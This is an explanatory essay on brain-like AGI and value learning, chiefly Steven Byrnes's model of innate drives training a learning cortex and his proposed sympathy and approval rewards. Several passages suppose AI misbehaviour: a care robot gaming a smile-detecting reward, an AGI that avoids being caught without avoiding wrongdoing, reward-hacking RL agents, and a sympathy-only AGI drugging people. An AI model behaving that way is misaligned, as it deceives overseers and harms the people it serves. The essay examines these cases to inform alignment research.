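# Brain-like AGI and alignment: can models of the human brain help give machines good values, and would such machines come first?

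## What brain-like AGI and value learning are

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (brain-like AGI) is hypothetical AI that would get its general intelligence from the same main algorithms as the human brain. Value learning is the problem of getting a machine to acquire the values its designers intend, whether from data, feedback or built-in drives. Humans are the only known general intelligence, and most humans care to some degree about other people. Some researchers therefore hope to learn how the brain gives rise to that caring and to use the answer in machines.

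Much of the vocabulary comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety as a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California. He laid out the subject in fifteen blog posts, first published in 2022 and revised several times since.

### How high to set the bar for AGI

In the opening post of that series, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes describes AGI as an algorithm that can "figure things out" and "get things done" roughly as most adult humans and human societies can, using tools such as language, science and technology. It is general in the way humans are, who reached the moon by inventing what the trip required, although they never evolved a specific capacity for it as birds did for building nests. "General" does not mean "universal" here, since no algorithm can solve every problem.

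Byrnes's test case for AGI is whether a system could write a business plan, found a company and grow it over some years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human stepping in. In June 2026 he judged that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained neural networks behind today's leading AI systems, fell far short of this because people still had to assign them tasks and keep the larger project on course. Very few individual people could pass the test either, but Byrnes has groups and societies of humans in mind as well as individuals, and he counts a group of cooperating AGIs as an AGI. He declines to say exactly where AGI begins.

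Other definitions are less demanding. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require only that an AI match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that LLMs already qualify. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where the four authors teach, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, the second is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. They place the leading LLMs at the second level and argue that general intelligence does not require the third.

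Seven months later OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question in mathematics. The company said that an unreleased model generated the proof and that its GPT-6 Astra model then formalized and verified it. Around the same time Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim. Neither defined AGI. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society compared Astra's results with decades of proposed tests and found that the field has no generally accepted definition.

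Part of the confusion comes from treating breadth and level of ability as a single quantity. As George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Which kind of AGI comes first depends heavily on the standard used. LLMs are already AGI by the standard of Chen and colleagues, and so came first, but the question is still open by Byrnes's standard. Below, "AGI" has Byrnes's meaning unless otherwise noted.

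### What makes an AGI brain-like

Something in the human brain and its surroundings gives people common sense and the ability to work things out. Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a program that researchers would write with similar ingredients, so that it could do the same intelligent things for the same underlying reasons. The term applies whether they copied those ingredients from neuroscience or discovered them independently.

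The likeness is at the level of the algorithm, and it leaves out a great deal:

- **Spiking neurons.** The program need not simulate nerve cells or their branches. Ordinary chips can run the same algorithm with different low-level operations.
- **A copied brain.** Running a detailed copy of one person's brain on a computer is whole brain emulation, a separate technology. Nor does brain-like AGI need every part of a brain. People born without a cerebellum, the large structure at the back of the skull, can hold jobs and live independently, so Byrnes expects engineers to drop whatever they can do without.
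- **Evolution.** Byrnes assumes that humans will write the learning algorithm, much as they do in machine learning now, and that the algorithm will then build up a vast store of knowledge from experience.
- **Consciousness.** His arguments are meant to hold whether or not the machine has any inner experience.
- **Human motives.** A brain-like AGI could want things that no human has ever wanted, and Byrnes expects this by default.

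The last item surprises people most, because "brain-like" suggests a mind like ours. In a talk to the research group EleutherAI, Byrnes gave high-functioning sociopaths as a partial illustration. They have human brains and human intelligence but seem to lack the ordinary motives of compassion and friendship. He thinks a machine without those motives would be easier to build than one with them, because somebody would have to add them.

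Byrnes distinguishes brain-like AGI from two other classes. "Prosaic" AGI would be developed from today's most successful machine learning, especially LLMs. The third class is everything else, such as a program that reran animal evolution on an enormous computer. To illustrate how hard it is to predict which kind will be built, he imagines someone in 1870 predicting what flying machines would look like. That person might have guessed that they would resemble birds, airships or neither. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds closely but left out the flapping, took propellers from airships, and added parts of their own.

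AGI could be just as mixed. If LLMs lack some ingredient of intelligence, Byrnes expects that somebody will add a component that supplies it, and that people will then argue about whether the result still counts as prosaic. He classifies systems by how they work, so a descendant of today's LLMs that used enough of the brain's methods could belong to two classes at once. Asked at EleutherAI what mattered most in calling a system brain-like, Byrnes said it was whether the system used model-based reinforcement learning.

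### Reinforcement learning in one small example

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns to act so as to obtain more reward. The reward function is the rule that scores what happens to it at each step. In animals, innate drives such as hunger and pain play this part. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. Kevin Murphy gives the standard formula in his overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The return from a given moment is

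r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there, given how it behaves.

Suppose a small robot stands at a junction with a low battery. A weak charger is one step to the right, and the robot's reward function gives 4 points for plugging in there. A good charger to the left is worth 10 points, but the robot reaches it on the third step and gets nothing for the first two. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1 points, against 4 for going right. If γ were below about 0.63, going right would be worth more, and at zero the robot would ignore everything beyond the next step.

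In an actor-critic agent, an actor selects actions and a critic estimates their value. After each step, the critic compares its estimate with what happened, and the agent uses the difference, called the temporal-difference error, to correct both parts. Suppose the good charger has broken, but the critic's estimate one step away from it is still 10. The robot steps forward and receives nothing, so the error is −10. If each correction moves the estimate by a tenth of the error, the estimate falls to 9. On the next trip, the estimate for the place one step further back also falls, because that place leads to one now worth less. Over many trips, the lower estimates spread back to the junction, and the actor stops choosing left.

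This is a slow way to learn that a charger is broken. A *model-based* agent also learns how its world works and uses this knowledge to plan. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with a model-free agent, which relies only on sample runs through the environment. If the robot can see from the junction that a door is shut across the left passage, its model predicts that the route ends at the door. The critic gives that plan a low score, and the robot goes right without trying the left passage first. In actor-critic model-based RL, the actor proposes plans, the critic evaluates them, and both use a learned model of the world.

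Byrnes holds that the human brain runs some version of this. People can predict that a trip to the shop will end with a candy bar, adjust their expectations after a ball bounces unexpectedly, avoid the stove after burning a finger, and reject a plan because they foresee that it will hurt. In *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*, he claims that brain-like AGI would differ from every known algorithm, but that the aspects that matter for safety would have much in common with actor-critic model-based RL. In his account, the innate drives sit mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and several other regions learn during life.

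Much of the argument about machine motives depends on the distinction between reward and value. Designers write the reward function, and the agent learns its value function from experience. Byrnes illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. The same learning algorithm would make it very good at winning if it were rewarded for winning, or very good at losing if it were rewarded for losing.

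### How a language model is made

An LLM starts with a different kind of training. Developers give a neural network enormous amounts of text and have it repeatedly predict the next word or fragment of a word. Each time, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the text that actually came next a little more probable. At this stage, the network isn't rewarded for the consequences of its output. It learns to reproduce the patterns of human writing directly, which makes this imitative learning. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, points out that predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

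Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and RL then shifts the LLM towards answers that the second network scores highly. Developers also apply RL to tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. Today's LLMs therefore learn from both imitation and reward. One of the main disputes between people who expect LLMs to grow into AGI and people who do not is how much of their ability comes from each.

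### The value-learning problem

Suppose a company builds a care robot to make patients happy. A program can't measure happiness directly, so the engineers reward the robot whenever its camera detects a smile. But holding a photograph of a smiling face in front of the camera would earn the same reward as making a patient happy, and a robot that is good at planning might well discover this. The reward function doesn't capture what the engineers meant, and the problem gets worse as the robot gets better at planning.

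Even a perfect reward function would leave a second gap, because the robot plans with its learned value function, which reflects the situations it has met so far. If contented patients and quiet rooms always went together during training, the robot may have come to value quiet rooms, and nobody would notice until one occurred without the other. A solution to value learning has to deal with both gaps and keep working in situations the designers didn't foresee.

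Neuroscience might help by supplying the *content* of human values. Researchers would work out what people care about, from their behaviour or brain recordings, and give the result to the machine. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, for example, proposed starting from the emotional systems that humans share with other mammals. Neuroscience might also identify the *drives* that produce values. Most children grow up with some attachment to other people without being given a list of principles, so perhaps a machine with similar drives and a suitable upbringing would too. Byrnes spends much of his effort trying to work out which innate rewards lie behind compassion and the wish to follow norms. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has a related interest in the many separate training signals that evolution seems to have built into the brain.

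The remaining possibility is the *learning architecture*, the way the brain forms concepts, makes plans and attaches value to them. Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, sees the brain as a general-purpose learning machine that deep learning increasingly resembles. Patrick Mineault and colleagues have surveyed many ways brain research could make AI safer, across all three kinds of help. Byrnes, however, tries to say as little as he can about the detailed workings of the cortex, because he thinks knowing them would be extremely useful for building AGI and only slightly useful for making it safe.

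### A plan for some, a threat for others

Some people who study brain-like AGI do not want anyone to build it. Byrnes compares his work to preparing for earthquakes, which people do without wanting them to happen. He expects that brain-like AGI would probably kill everyone if it were built without a solution to the value-learning problem, and he studies it because he thinks somebody is likely to build it anyway. Cannell and some others, however, see a brain-like design as a possible route to safe AI, because the human brain, the only general intelligence we know, sometimes produces altruism.

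People who want to build brain-like AGI and people who fear that others will build it need many of the same facts. If human kindness depends on a few innate drives that engineers could reproduce, that is good news for both groups. They disagree about whether to speed up work on brain-like AGI, and that question depends as much on timing as on biology. A method for making brain-like machines kind would come too late to shape the first AGI if systems descended from LLMs got there earlier, and it would enter a very different world if those systems had already taken over most human work.

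There are two questions to answer. The first is whether engineers can build what neuroscience has learned about human motivation into a machine, and whether the machine would then have good values. The second is whether brain-like AGI would arrive before AGI descended from today's language models, or before such models had automated most of the economy.

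## The theory that an innate reward system trains the human cortex

Engineers can't copy whatever makes people care about each other until someone works out where in the brain it comes from. Byrnes proposes that a small, mostly fixed part of the brain trains a much larger part that begins life with almost no useful knowledge. Byrnes's *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (2020) gives an early version of this theory, in which the neocortex learns, plans and acts while older regions monitor it and send it rewards. The later version includes much more detail about how signals pass between the two parts.

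### A cortex that starts without knowledge

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), Byrnes proposes that regions making up more than 90% of the human brain by volume learn from scratch, meaning that their output is at first no more useful to the animal than random output and becomes useful only as the animal learns. He calls these regions the Learning Subsystem. They include the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet), the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum. The hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain, make up most of what he calls the Steering Subsystem, which works from birth.

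Genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring plan and the speed at which each region learns, so learning from scratch differs from the old idea of the blank slate. Similarly, an artificial neural network with random starting weights may have an elaborate structure chosen by its designers, but its first outputs are still useless. Learning from scratch also does not have to mean learning from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird with an inborn ability to judge a good song but no inborn recipe for singing one. It could find the recipe by trial and error, and most people would still call the song innate.

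Newborns provide one kind of evidence, because if the cortex starts out useless, the brainstem and hypothalamus must control whatever useful things a newborn does. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. But evidence from infants is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Older infants' abilities may be learned, since a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, and some learning probably happens in the womb.

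Byrnes's second argument is that the cortex looks broadly alike everywhere, although different parts handle vision, language and planning. A single learning algorithm could acquire all these skills from different inputs, but it is much harder to see how near-identical circuits could contain them all from the start.

His third argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The adult cerebellum alone has about 50 billion of them. Byrnes thinks the fine detail of their wiring is random, so the neurons downstream would have to learn what each mixture means. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the equivalent wiring, but he is less sure that the same is true of vertebrates.

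Byrnes believes in learning from scratch mainly because he has assumed it for years and keeps finding satisfying explanations of other facts about the brain. That is a good reason for him to continue, but it should carry less weight with others. A resourceful theorist can often find an explanation that fits, and few neuroscientists have tried to develop rival explanations in similar detail.

### How an innate circuit can respond to a learned idea

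Mice run from a dark shape that grows larger overhead, which is often a bird. In *Two subsystems* (2022), Byrnes argues that the detector for this shape has to be in the brainstem. The visual cortex might learn to represent such shapes, but genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will do so, so they can't wire those neurons to the circuit for running away. In his view, this is why the brain needs two visual systems, one learned and one innate.

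Abstract ideas make the difficulty much worse. Adam Marblestone, in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. His shame would come largely from innate circuits, yet those circuits contain nothing that represents "scientist" or "admire". Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, makes the same point about the fear of death. Engineers have difficulty finding the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network, and Turner thinks it would be about as hard for the genome to locate the concept of death in a brain.

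Byrnes's solution is a large set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. He places most of them in the striatum and nearby structures, including part of the amygdala. Each one learns to predict a single innate signal, such as the one for goosebumps, tears or the stress hormone cortisol. It receives many inputs from the cortex and gives more weight to those that help it predict that signal. If someone has cried over kittens shivering in the rain, the neurons that represent this scene now predict tears, so just imagining it can bring on tears.

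Together, the predictors reduce any thought to a list of perhaps hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each person's cortex may store the idea of a kitten differently, but the entry for tears means the same thing in everyone, so fixed circuits can respond to that entry.

Turner's argument therefore rules out less than it may seem to. One possible objection is that the genome could encode a few rough examples of a tree and a way to find whichever neurons respond to them most strongly. Thought Assessors do something similar: innate reactions mark the examples, and learning finds the neurons. This method is imprecise because a predictor will use anything that happened to accompany the innate reaction, the same fault that led the care robot to value quiet rooms.

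### The long-term predictor and its two modes

Byrnes explains his toy "long-term predictor" with the example of digestion, which works better if the body makes enzymes before food arrives. Its core is a short-term predictor, which learns to predict a training signal a fraction of a second ahead, say 0.3 seconds. An innate circuit controls a switch that sets the source of the training signal.

In *override mode*, the innate circuit controls enzyme production regardless of the prediction. It increases production if the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, and stops production if the body has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come. In both cases, the circuit's signal is also the correct answer from which the predictor learns.

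In *defer-to-predictor mode*, the innate circuit receives no evidence either way, so it passes the prediction on. The body makes the predicted amount of enzymes, and the same output returns to the predictor as its training signal. While the situation stays the same, the prediction matches this signal and the predictor learns nothing. When the situation changes, the new prediction becomes the training target for the moment before. An animal that smells food, then sees it, then bites into it will therefore learn to start making enzymes when it smells the food.

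Byrnes takes a human example from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished for good. On Byrnes's reading, the fear predictors kept repeating the same prediction until the brainstem overrode them and calmed the body, and this override retrained them. The story fits the circuit well, but it is one man's recollection, and other accounts of how fear fades could also explain it.

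Byrnes has reasoned through the circuit without simulating it. One reader objected that a loop with a built-in delay might oscillate instead of settling. Byrnes replied that bodily reactions such as a startle change too slowly for that. His reply is plausible, but a simulation would answer the objection better.

### The temporal-difference rule, worked through

The short-term predictor in its loop is close to a standard method in reinforcement learning. The previous section described its correction signal, the temporal-difference error, in words. The formula is

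error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the estimated value of the situation the agent has just left, V(s′) is the estimate for the one it has entered, r is the reward received on the way, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose an animal hears a tone and, after a short pause, gets juice worth a reward of 1. Let γ be 1, let each correction change V(s) by half the error, and let all values start at 0. For simplicity, the value of the time before the tone stays at 0, since the animal cannot tell when the tone will come.

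On the first trial, the error is zero until the juice arrives. It is then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of the pause rises to 0.5. On the second trial, moving from the tone into the pause gives an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 before the juice arrives, and the value of the tone rises to 0.25. The juice then gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half as large as on the first trial. On the third trial, there is an error of 0.25 as soon as the tone sounds.

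| Trial | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The errors in each row add up to 1 because the values cancel, each being added once and subtracted once. Learning moves the surprise to the earliest moment at which the animal could have known the juice was coming, without changing the total surprise in a trial. If the juice fails to come after learning, the error at the moment it was due is 0 − 1 = −1. Some dopamine neurons fire in much this pattern, which is the main reason neuroscientists became interested in the rule.

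The r in the formula doesn't have to be a reward. AIhub's *The successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) explains that the method can make long-range predictions of any quantity. Byrnes relies on this when he uses the same kind of circuit for enzymes, tears and the overall goodness of a plan.

Byrnes's circuit differs from the textbook version. In defer mode its error is V(s′) − V(s), and in an override with the value R it is R − V(s). With one reward at the end of each trial, this gives the table above. But if two drops of juice came one after the other, the textbook value of the tone would rise to 2, the sum of the rewards, while its value in Byrnes's circuit would settle at 1, because the circuit predicts only the next override. He thinks the brain is closer to his version. For example, a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad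 afterwards as one that hurts for 20.

As with the robot's broken charger, knowledge moves back only one step per trial. People plan holidays a month ahead, but at 0.3 seconds a step, learning to do so this way would take nearly nine million holidays. Byrnes answers that thoughts last for many steps. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so a predictor can connect it with food after a single meal.

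### How the brain keeps or drops a plan

Someone downstairs feels cold and thinks of a warm sweater upstairs. In Byrnes's model, the cortex produces this thought, and one of the Thought Assessors estimates its *valence*, which is how good the thought is, all things considered. The Steering Subsystem has no independent evidence yet, so it uses this estimate, and the good valence keeps the plan going for the thirty seconds it takes to climb the stairs. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits that respond to warmth replace the estimate with their own signal, and the Thought Assessor learns from the difference.

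If the valence is bad, the cortex drops the thought and produces another. Byrnes thinks this happens one thought at a time, because a plan occupies much of the cortex and two plans would need the same neurons to fire in different patterns. He imagines a fish that comes to a gap in the kelp while swimming home. For a quarter of a second, it considers turning off toward the reef. If that plan scores worse than going home, the fish returns to its first plan and swims on with at most a slight twitch.

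In the terms of the previous section, the cortex is both the actor and the model of the world, and the valence predictor is the critic. The innate part has no plans or understanding of the world, and the cortex cannot sustain a thought that the innate part marks as bad, so Byrnes warns against picturing the subsystems as two agents in conflict, a wise cortex and a brutish old brain.

### Does every human motive begin with an innate reward?

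A hunger striker wants to eat and also wants freedom. Byrnes holds that both desires come ultimately from innate drives, the desire for freedom by way of social drives such as the one behind pride. Many people would instead attribute the desire to eat to instinct and the desire for freedom to reason. If Byrnes is right, engineers who want a machine to care about justice have to find the right drives, because making the machine more intelligent will not make it care. He and others give three arguments for this view.

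The first argument starts from the size of the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. Storing just one bit for each of the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells would take about six gigabytes, and one bit can specify very little about where a cell connects. The genome therefore cannot list the brain's wiring cell by cell, and it cannot encode a finished concept of justice that way. But short rules can generate large, orderly structures, so a small genome still allows plenty of innate organization of that kind. The argument makes prewired adult concepts unlikely but leaves open whether motives need a reward signal.

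The second argument, unlike the first, is about reward. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learns games by planning with its own model of them. Byrnes says that if its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. This is because, under the temporal-difference rule, if every reward is 0 and all values start at 0, every error is also 0, so the agent never has a reason to prefer one action to another.

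That is convincing for agents of this type, but the brain might have other ways to acquire a motive. A language model learns to write like people with aims in its first stage of training, when it imitates text and gets no reward. Byrnes replies that nothing in biology turns observation directly into behaviour in this way and that human imitation works differently. The argument therefore depends on his view of human imitation, which researchers could test. The theory would also become impossible to refute if every new source of motivation were called an innate drive, as Byrnes already calls curiosity.

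The third argument comes from David Hume, who held that no set of statements about what *is* the case implies a statement about what *ought* to be. Left alone, the cortex learns to predict what it will see, hear and feel, and Byrnes says that this produces only "is" statements. He accepts that some philosophers reject Hume's principle. A further problem is that the principle concerns logical inference, whereas the question here is what causes a brain to pursue something. A system can bring about a result without inferring that it should, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room warm.

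Byrnes has a better version of the argument that doesn't rely on philosophy. Someone who predicts that they will sing and then sings is right, but so is someone who predicts that they will dance and then dances. Accurate prediction therefore cannot favour singing over dancing, so something else has to. And if we ask why the hunger striker wants freedom, and then why they want whatever freedom brings, the answers must eventually reach something that simply feels good or bad.

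I think this last point has to be right in some form, but it establishes less than Byrnes needs.

An innate starting point could be many separate signals rather than one reward, and it would not determine what a person comes to value. Two people with the same hunger drive can love different foods, and two with the same social drives can join opposite sides of a war. An engineer who copied the drives exactly would still have to work out what upbringing would turn them into good values.

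### The case for more built-in knowledge

Many researchers think the cortex has more built in than Byrnes believes. He names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialized cognitive modules. He also names Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as reasoning with structured programs. A learner with no built-in expectations has too many possible explanations for what it sees, yet young children learn quickly from little data. Byrnes can accept some of this, since an innate architecture also makes certain patterns easier to learn. He disagrees with these researchers about whether the cortex holds working knowledge before it has learned anything.

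A reader named Jan pressed this point in the comments on Byrnes's post on learning from scratch. Animals have seen edges for as long as eyes have existed, so evolution had good reason to prepare the visual cortex to detect them. Neurons there respond to edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids experimenters have kept shut. Byrnes notes that waves of activity in the retina before birth could serve as training data. But if genes produce that data, what is learned from scratch becomes hard to distinguish from what is innate. Jan asked when in development the brain counts as "initialized", and there is no obvious answer.

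Byrnes replied by asking whether a program that learns from scratch could do what the cortex does, and for the same reasons. Jan agreed that it could, though perhaps more slowly. That concession matters more for building machines than the dispute about edges does.

Other critics compare evolution to the first stage of training a language model, and say that the cortex arrives "pretrained". Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that a pretrained network keeps its learned weights, whereas what an animal learns disappears when it dies and only slightly altered genes pass to the next generation. This weakens the analogy but does not rule out innate skills, because evolution can still favour genes that build useful circuits.

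In his 2019 critique of pure learning, Anthony Zador draws nearly the opposite lesson from the small genome. He argues that animals owe much of their behaviour to innate wiring, which the genome encodes as compressed rules. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ sharply. The objection is fair, because a foal's ability to walk soon after birth reveals little about its cortex if the brainstem controls its legs. But the objection does not show that the cortex lacks compressed rules of its own.

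Language was long the standard example of innate knowledge because Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to learn grammar without it. CompCogNeuro's *Predictive learning* says language models have settled the question by learning language with no significant innate knowledge. The models do show that this is possible, but they are trained on vastly more language than any child hears, so children might still need some innate knowledge to learn from less.

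Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects on genetic grounds to shard theory, a related account by Pope and Turner in which values develop from reward during life. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he argues that genes influence the structure of the cortex and continue to shape the brain long after birth. Byrnes replies that a network with random weights can have as much innate architecture as its designers like, and that innate drives change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty. Genes could therefore affect people's values through their drives without building any values into the cortex.

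Another objection is that intelligence needs a body. Byrnes replies that the Irish writer Christopher Nolan was quadriplegic all his life, and that engineers could give an AGI a robot body or simulated hormones if it needed them. This reply is more convincing for intelligence than for values. In Byrnes's model, innate circuits draw on pain, hunger and hormone levels, and nobody knows how much human sympathy depends on having a body that can suffer.

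### Marblestone's many training signals

Marblestone accepts that the cortex learns, but places most of the innate complexity in the system that trains it. His title is a reply to computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple general methods with enormous computing power beat designs based on human insight. Marblestone divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but have barely explored the third, where they may still have something to learn from the brain.

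In 2016 he proposed that evolution built many specialized cost functions, which are scores that a learner tries to reduce, and that these train different parts of the cortex. Evolution supplied intermediate rewards for things like warmth, play and exploration, because an animal scored only on survival and reproduction would be dead or childless before it had learned anything. Differences in these rewards lead squirrels to learn to bury nuts and humans to learn social deception, even though the two species have similar learning machinery.

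Learning one concept from a simple innate signal can also help an infant learn another. Marblestone cites a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, in which an infant starts with an innate detector for one thing setting another in motion. The thing that causes the motion is usually a hand, so the detector teaches the infant to recognize hands. People tend to look at their hands while using them, so the infant can then use hands and an innate face detector to learn to follow another person's gaze, without the genome having to encode the concept of gaze.

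This keeps much of the innate structure that believers in innate modules argue for, but puts it in a different place. It also makes engineers' job harder. A team might find and copy the drives that produce human kindness if there are only a handful. But if kindness depends on hundreds of signals arriving in the right order during childhood, copying a few could produce something quite unlike it. Marblestone says that Byrnes's proposals are not yet fully worked out, either as biology or as algorithms, and that testing them without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition".

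### What theory alone cannot settle

Settling some of these disputes will take an experiment. If the cortex were found to control a useful behaviour before the animal had any chance to learn it, that would be direct evidence against learning from scratch. The argument that motives need an innate source would still hold, because that source could be partly in the cortex.

Theory alone also can't establish which drives people have. It can show that an innate circuit could respond to a friend's distress by way of learned predictors, and Byrnes has proposed specific drives for sympathy and approval. But a reward for relieving someone's distress and a reward for no longer having to see it would often produce the same behaviour. Either could lead a person to help, but someone with the second would walk away if that were easier. Learning which one evolution gave us requires evidence from brains.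 A machine built with the second might look kind until it found an easier way to avoid seeing distress.

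## Theoretical arguments about giving machines human social drives

Byrnes has proposed specific innate drives to explain why people sometimes help a person in distress when they could look away. He spent four months on the separate question of whether a machine with those drives would help too, and published the results in July 2026 as *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

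### Two ways to choose a machine's motives

Byrnes sees two broad routes to a brain-like AGI with good motives. In "controlled AGI", the designers decide what the machine should want and install that motive. In "social-instinct AGI", they write a reward function modelled on the drives behind human compassion and norm-following, and the machine develops its values from that function. Byrnes works on social-instinct AGI and is much more pessimistic about controlled AGI.

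One difficulty with installing a chosen motive is that the best candidates are complicated. Designers might want an AGI to pursue whatever people would want if they knew more, but nobody knows how to give a brain-like AGI that motive. Byrnes thinks designers could install simpler targets, such as concrete objects, results that a program can check immediately, or other people's feelings.

He proposes starting with human instincts but not copying them wholesale, since they include bloodlust and status-seeking, and an AGI would not grow up in a human body or at human speed. He starts with them because if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, and if humans can't, no plan will work. This argument shows only that a solution may exist, not how human-like the machines would have to be.

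### The empty slot in the program

Byrnes holds that nobody knows what reward function would keep a brain-like AGI from trying to kill everyone. In 2025 he called for a research field devoted to this problem and named it reward function design. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he guesses that the human genome builds in compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code.

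Developers of LLMs seem to avoid the problem by rewarding the model with scores from a second network trained on people's preferences. Byrnes gives two reasons why this would fail for brain-like AGI. First, a network that scores only behaviour can't distinguish an agent that avoids doing wrong from one that avoids being caught, so it rewards both. Second, the scores only slightly adjust an LLM that has already learned to write like a person, whereas in a brain-like AGI the reward would have to produce all competent behaviour from scratch.

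An LLM optimized too hard for high scores may start printing "bean bean bean", which is harmless. Byrnes expects a powerful RL agent to instead find clever ways to earn the reward. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior and its results. He thinks people become compassionate because their reward function also responds to their thoughts.

### How a friend's feelings could become a reward

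In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes how innate circuits could use learned predictors to respond to a friend's sadness:

1. Brainstem circuits detect simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and turn on an internal signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".
2. A learned predictor, like those for tears or digestive enzymes, comes to turn on the same signal when the person is absent but on one's mind.
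3. The signal briefly draws attention away from one's own body. For a fraction of a second, the part of the cortex that normally represents one's own feelings can represent the other person's.
4. The Steering Subsystem treats the feeling it detects at that moment as the other person's and issues a reward or a punishment.

The predictors also have to learn at the right times. Someone who notices a spider while daydreaming about Taylor Swift should come to fear spiders, not Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the spider first seizes the person's attention, and only then does the predictor learn.

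In simplified form, the resulting reward is

reward ≈ friend or enemy × importance × apparent feeling

where the first term is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, importance is the bodily arousal the other person causes, and apparent feeling is positive for pleasure and negative for pain. A friend's pain is therefore punishing, while an enemy's pain is rewarding. Byrnes suspects that many sociopaths have unusually low arousal. This would shrink all their social rewards towards zero but leave hunger at full strength.

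In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides these rewards into four drives, depending on whether the other person is thinking about oneself:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want my friend to be happy | Approval Reward: I want my friend to think well of me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want my enemy to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

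Byrnes would leave out the two drives towards enemies by fixing the first term at "friend". An AGI could still stop a bully out of sympathy for the victim. But the circuit represents other people's feelings using one's own capacity for feeling, so an AGI without spite might misread spiteful people. He thinks it may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

He is less confident about the more specific parts of his proposal. He is sure of the innate detectors and the predictors but calls the drives themselves speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has yet found the neurons that would mark a person as friend or enemy.

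### What sympathy and approval each do

Sympathy Reward has to work when the friend is out of sight, and Byrnes again uses a spider to explain how it could. If a spider were punishing only when seen, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. The reward function itself must therefore respond to the thought of a nearby spider, and likewise to the thought of a suffering friend.

This makes looking away less effective, but people can still relieve the discomfort by thinking about something else, seeing the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than human, or persuading themselves that the person is fine. Sympathy Reward therefore gives people a motive to ignore suffering as well as to end it. Byrnes thinks people often help anyway partly because they like to imagine that others would admire their compassion.

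A powerful AGI motivated by sympathy alone would also be dangerous. If it wanted only for others to have pleasant feelings, it might put everyone on a heroin drip. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward stops most people from wanting such things, because it leads them to respect other people's wishes and follow norms.

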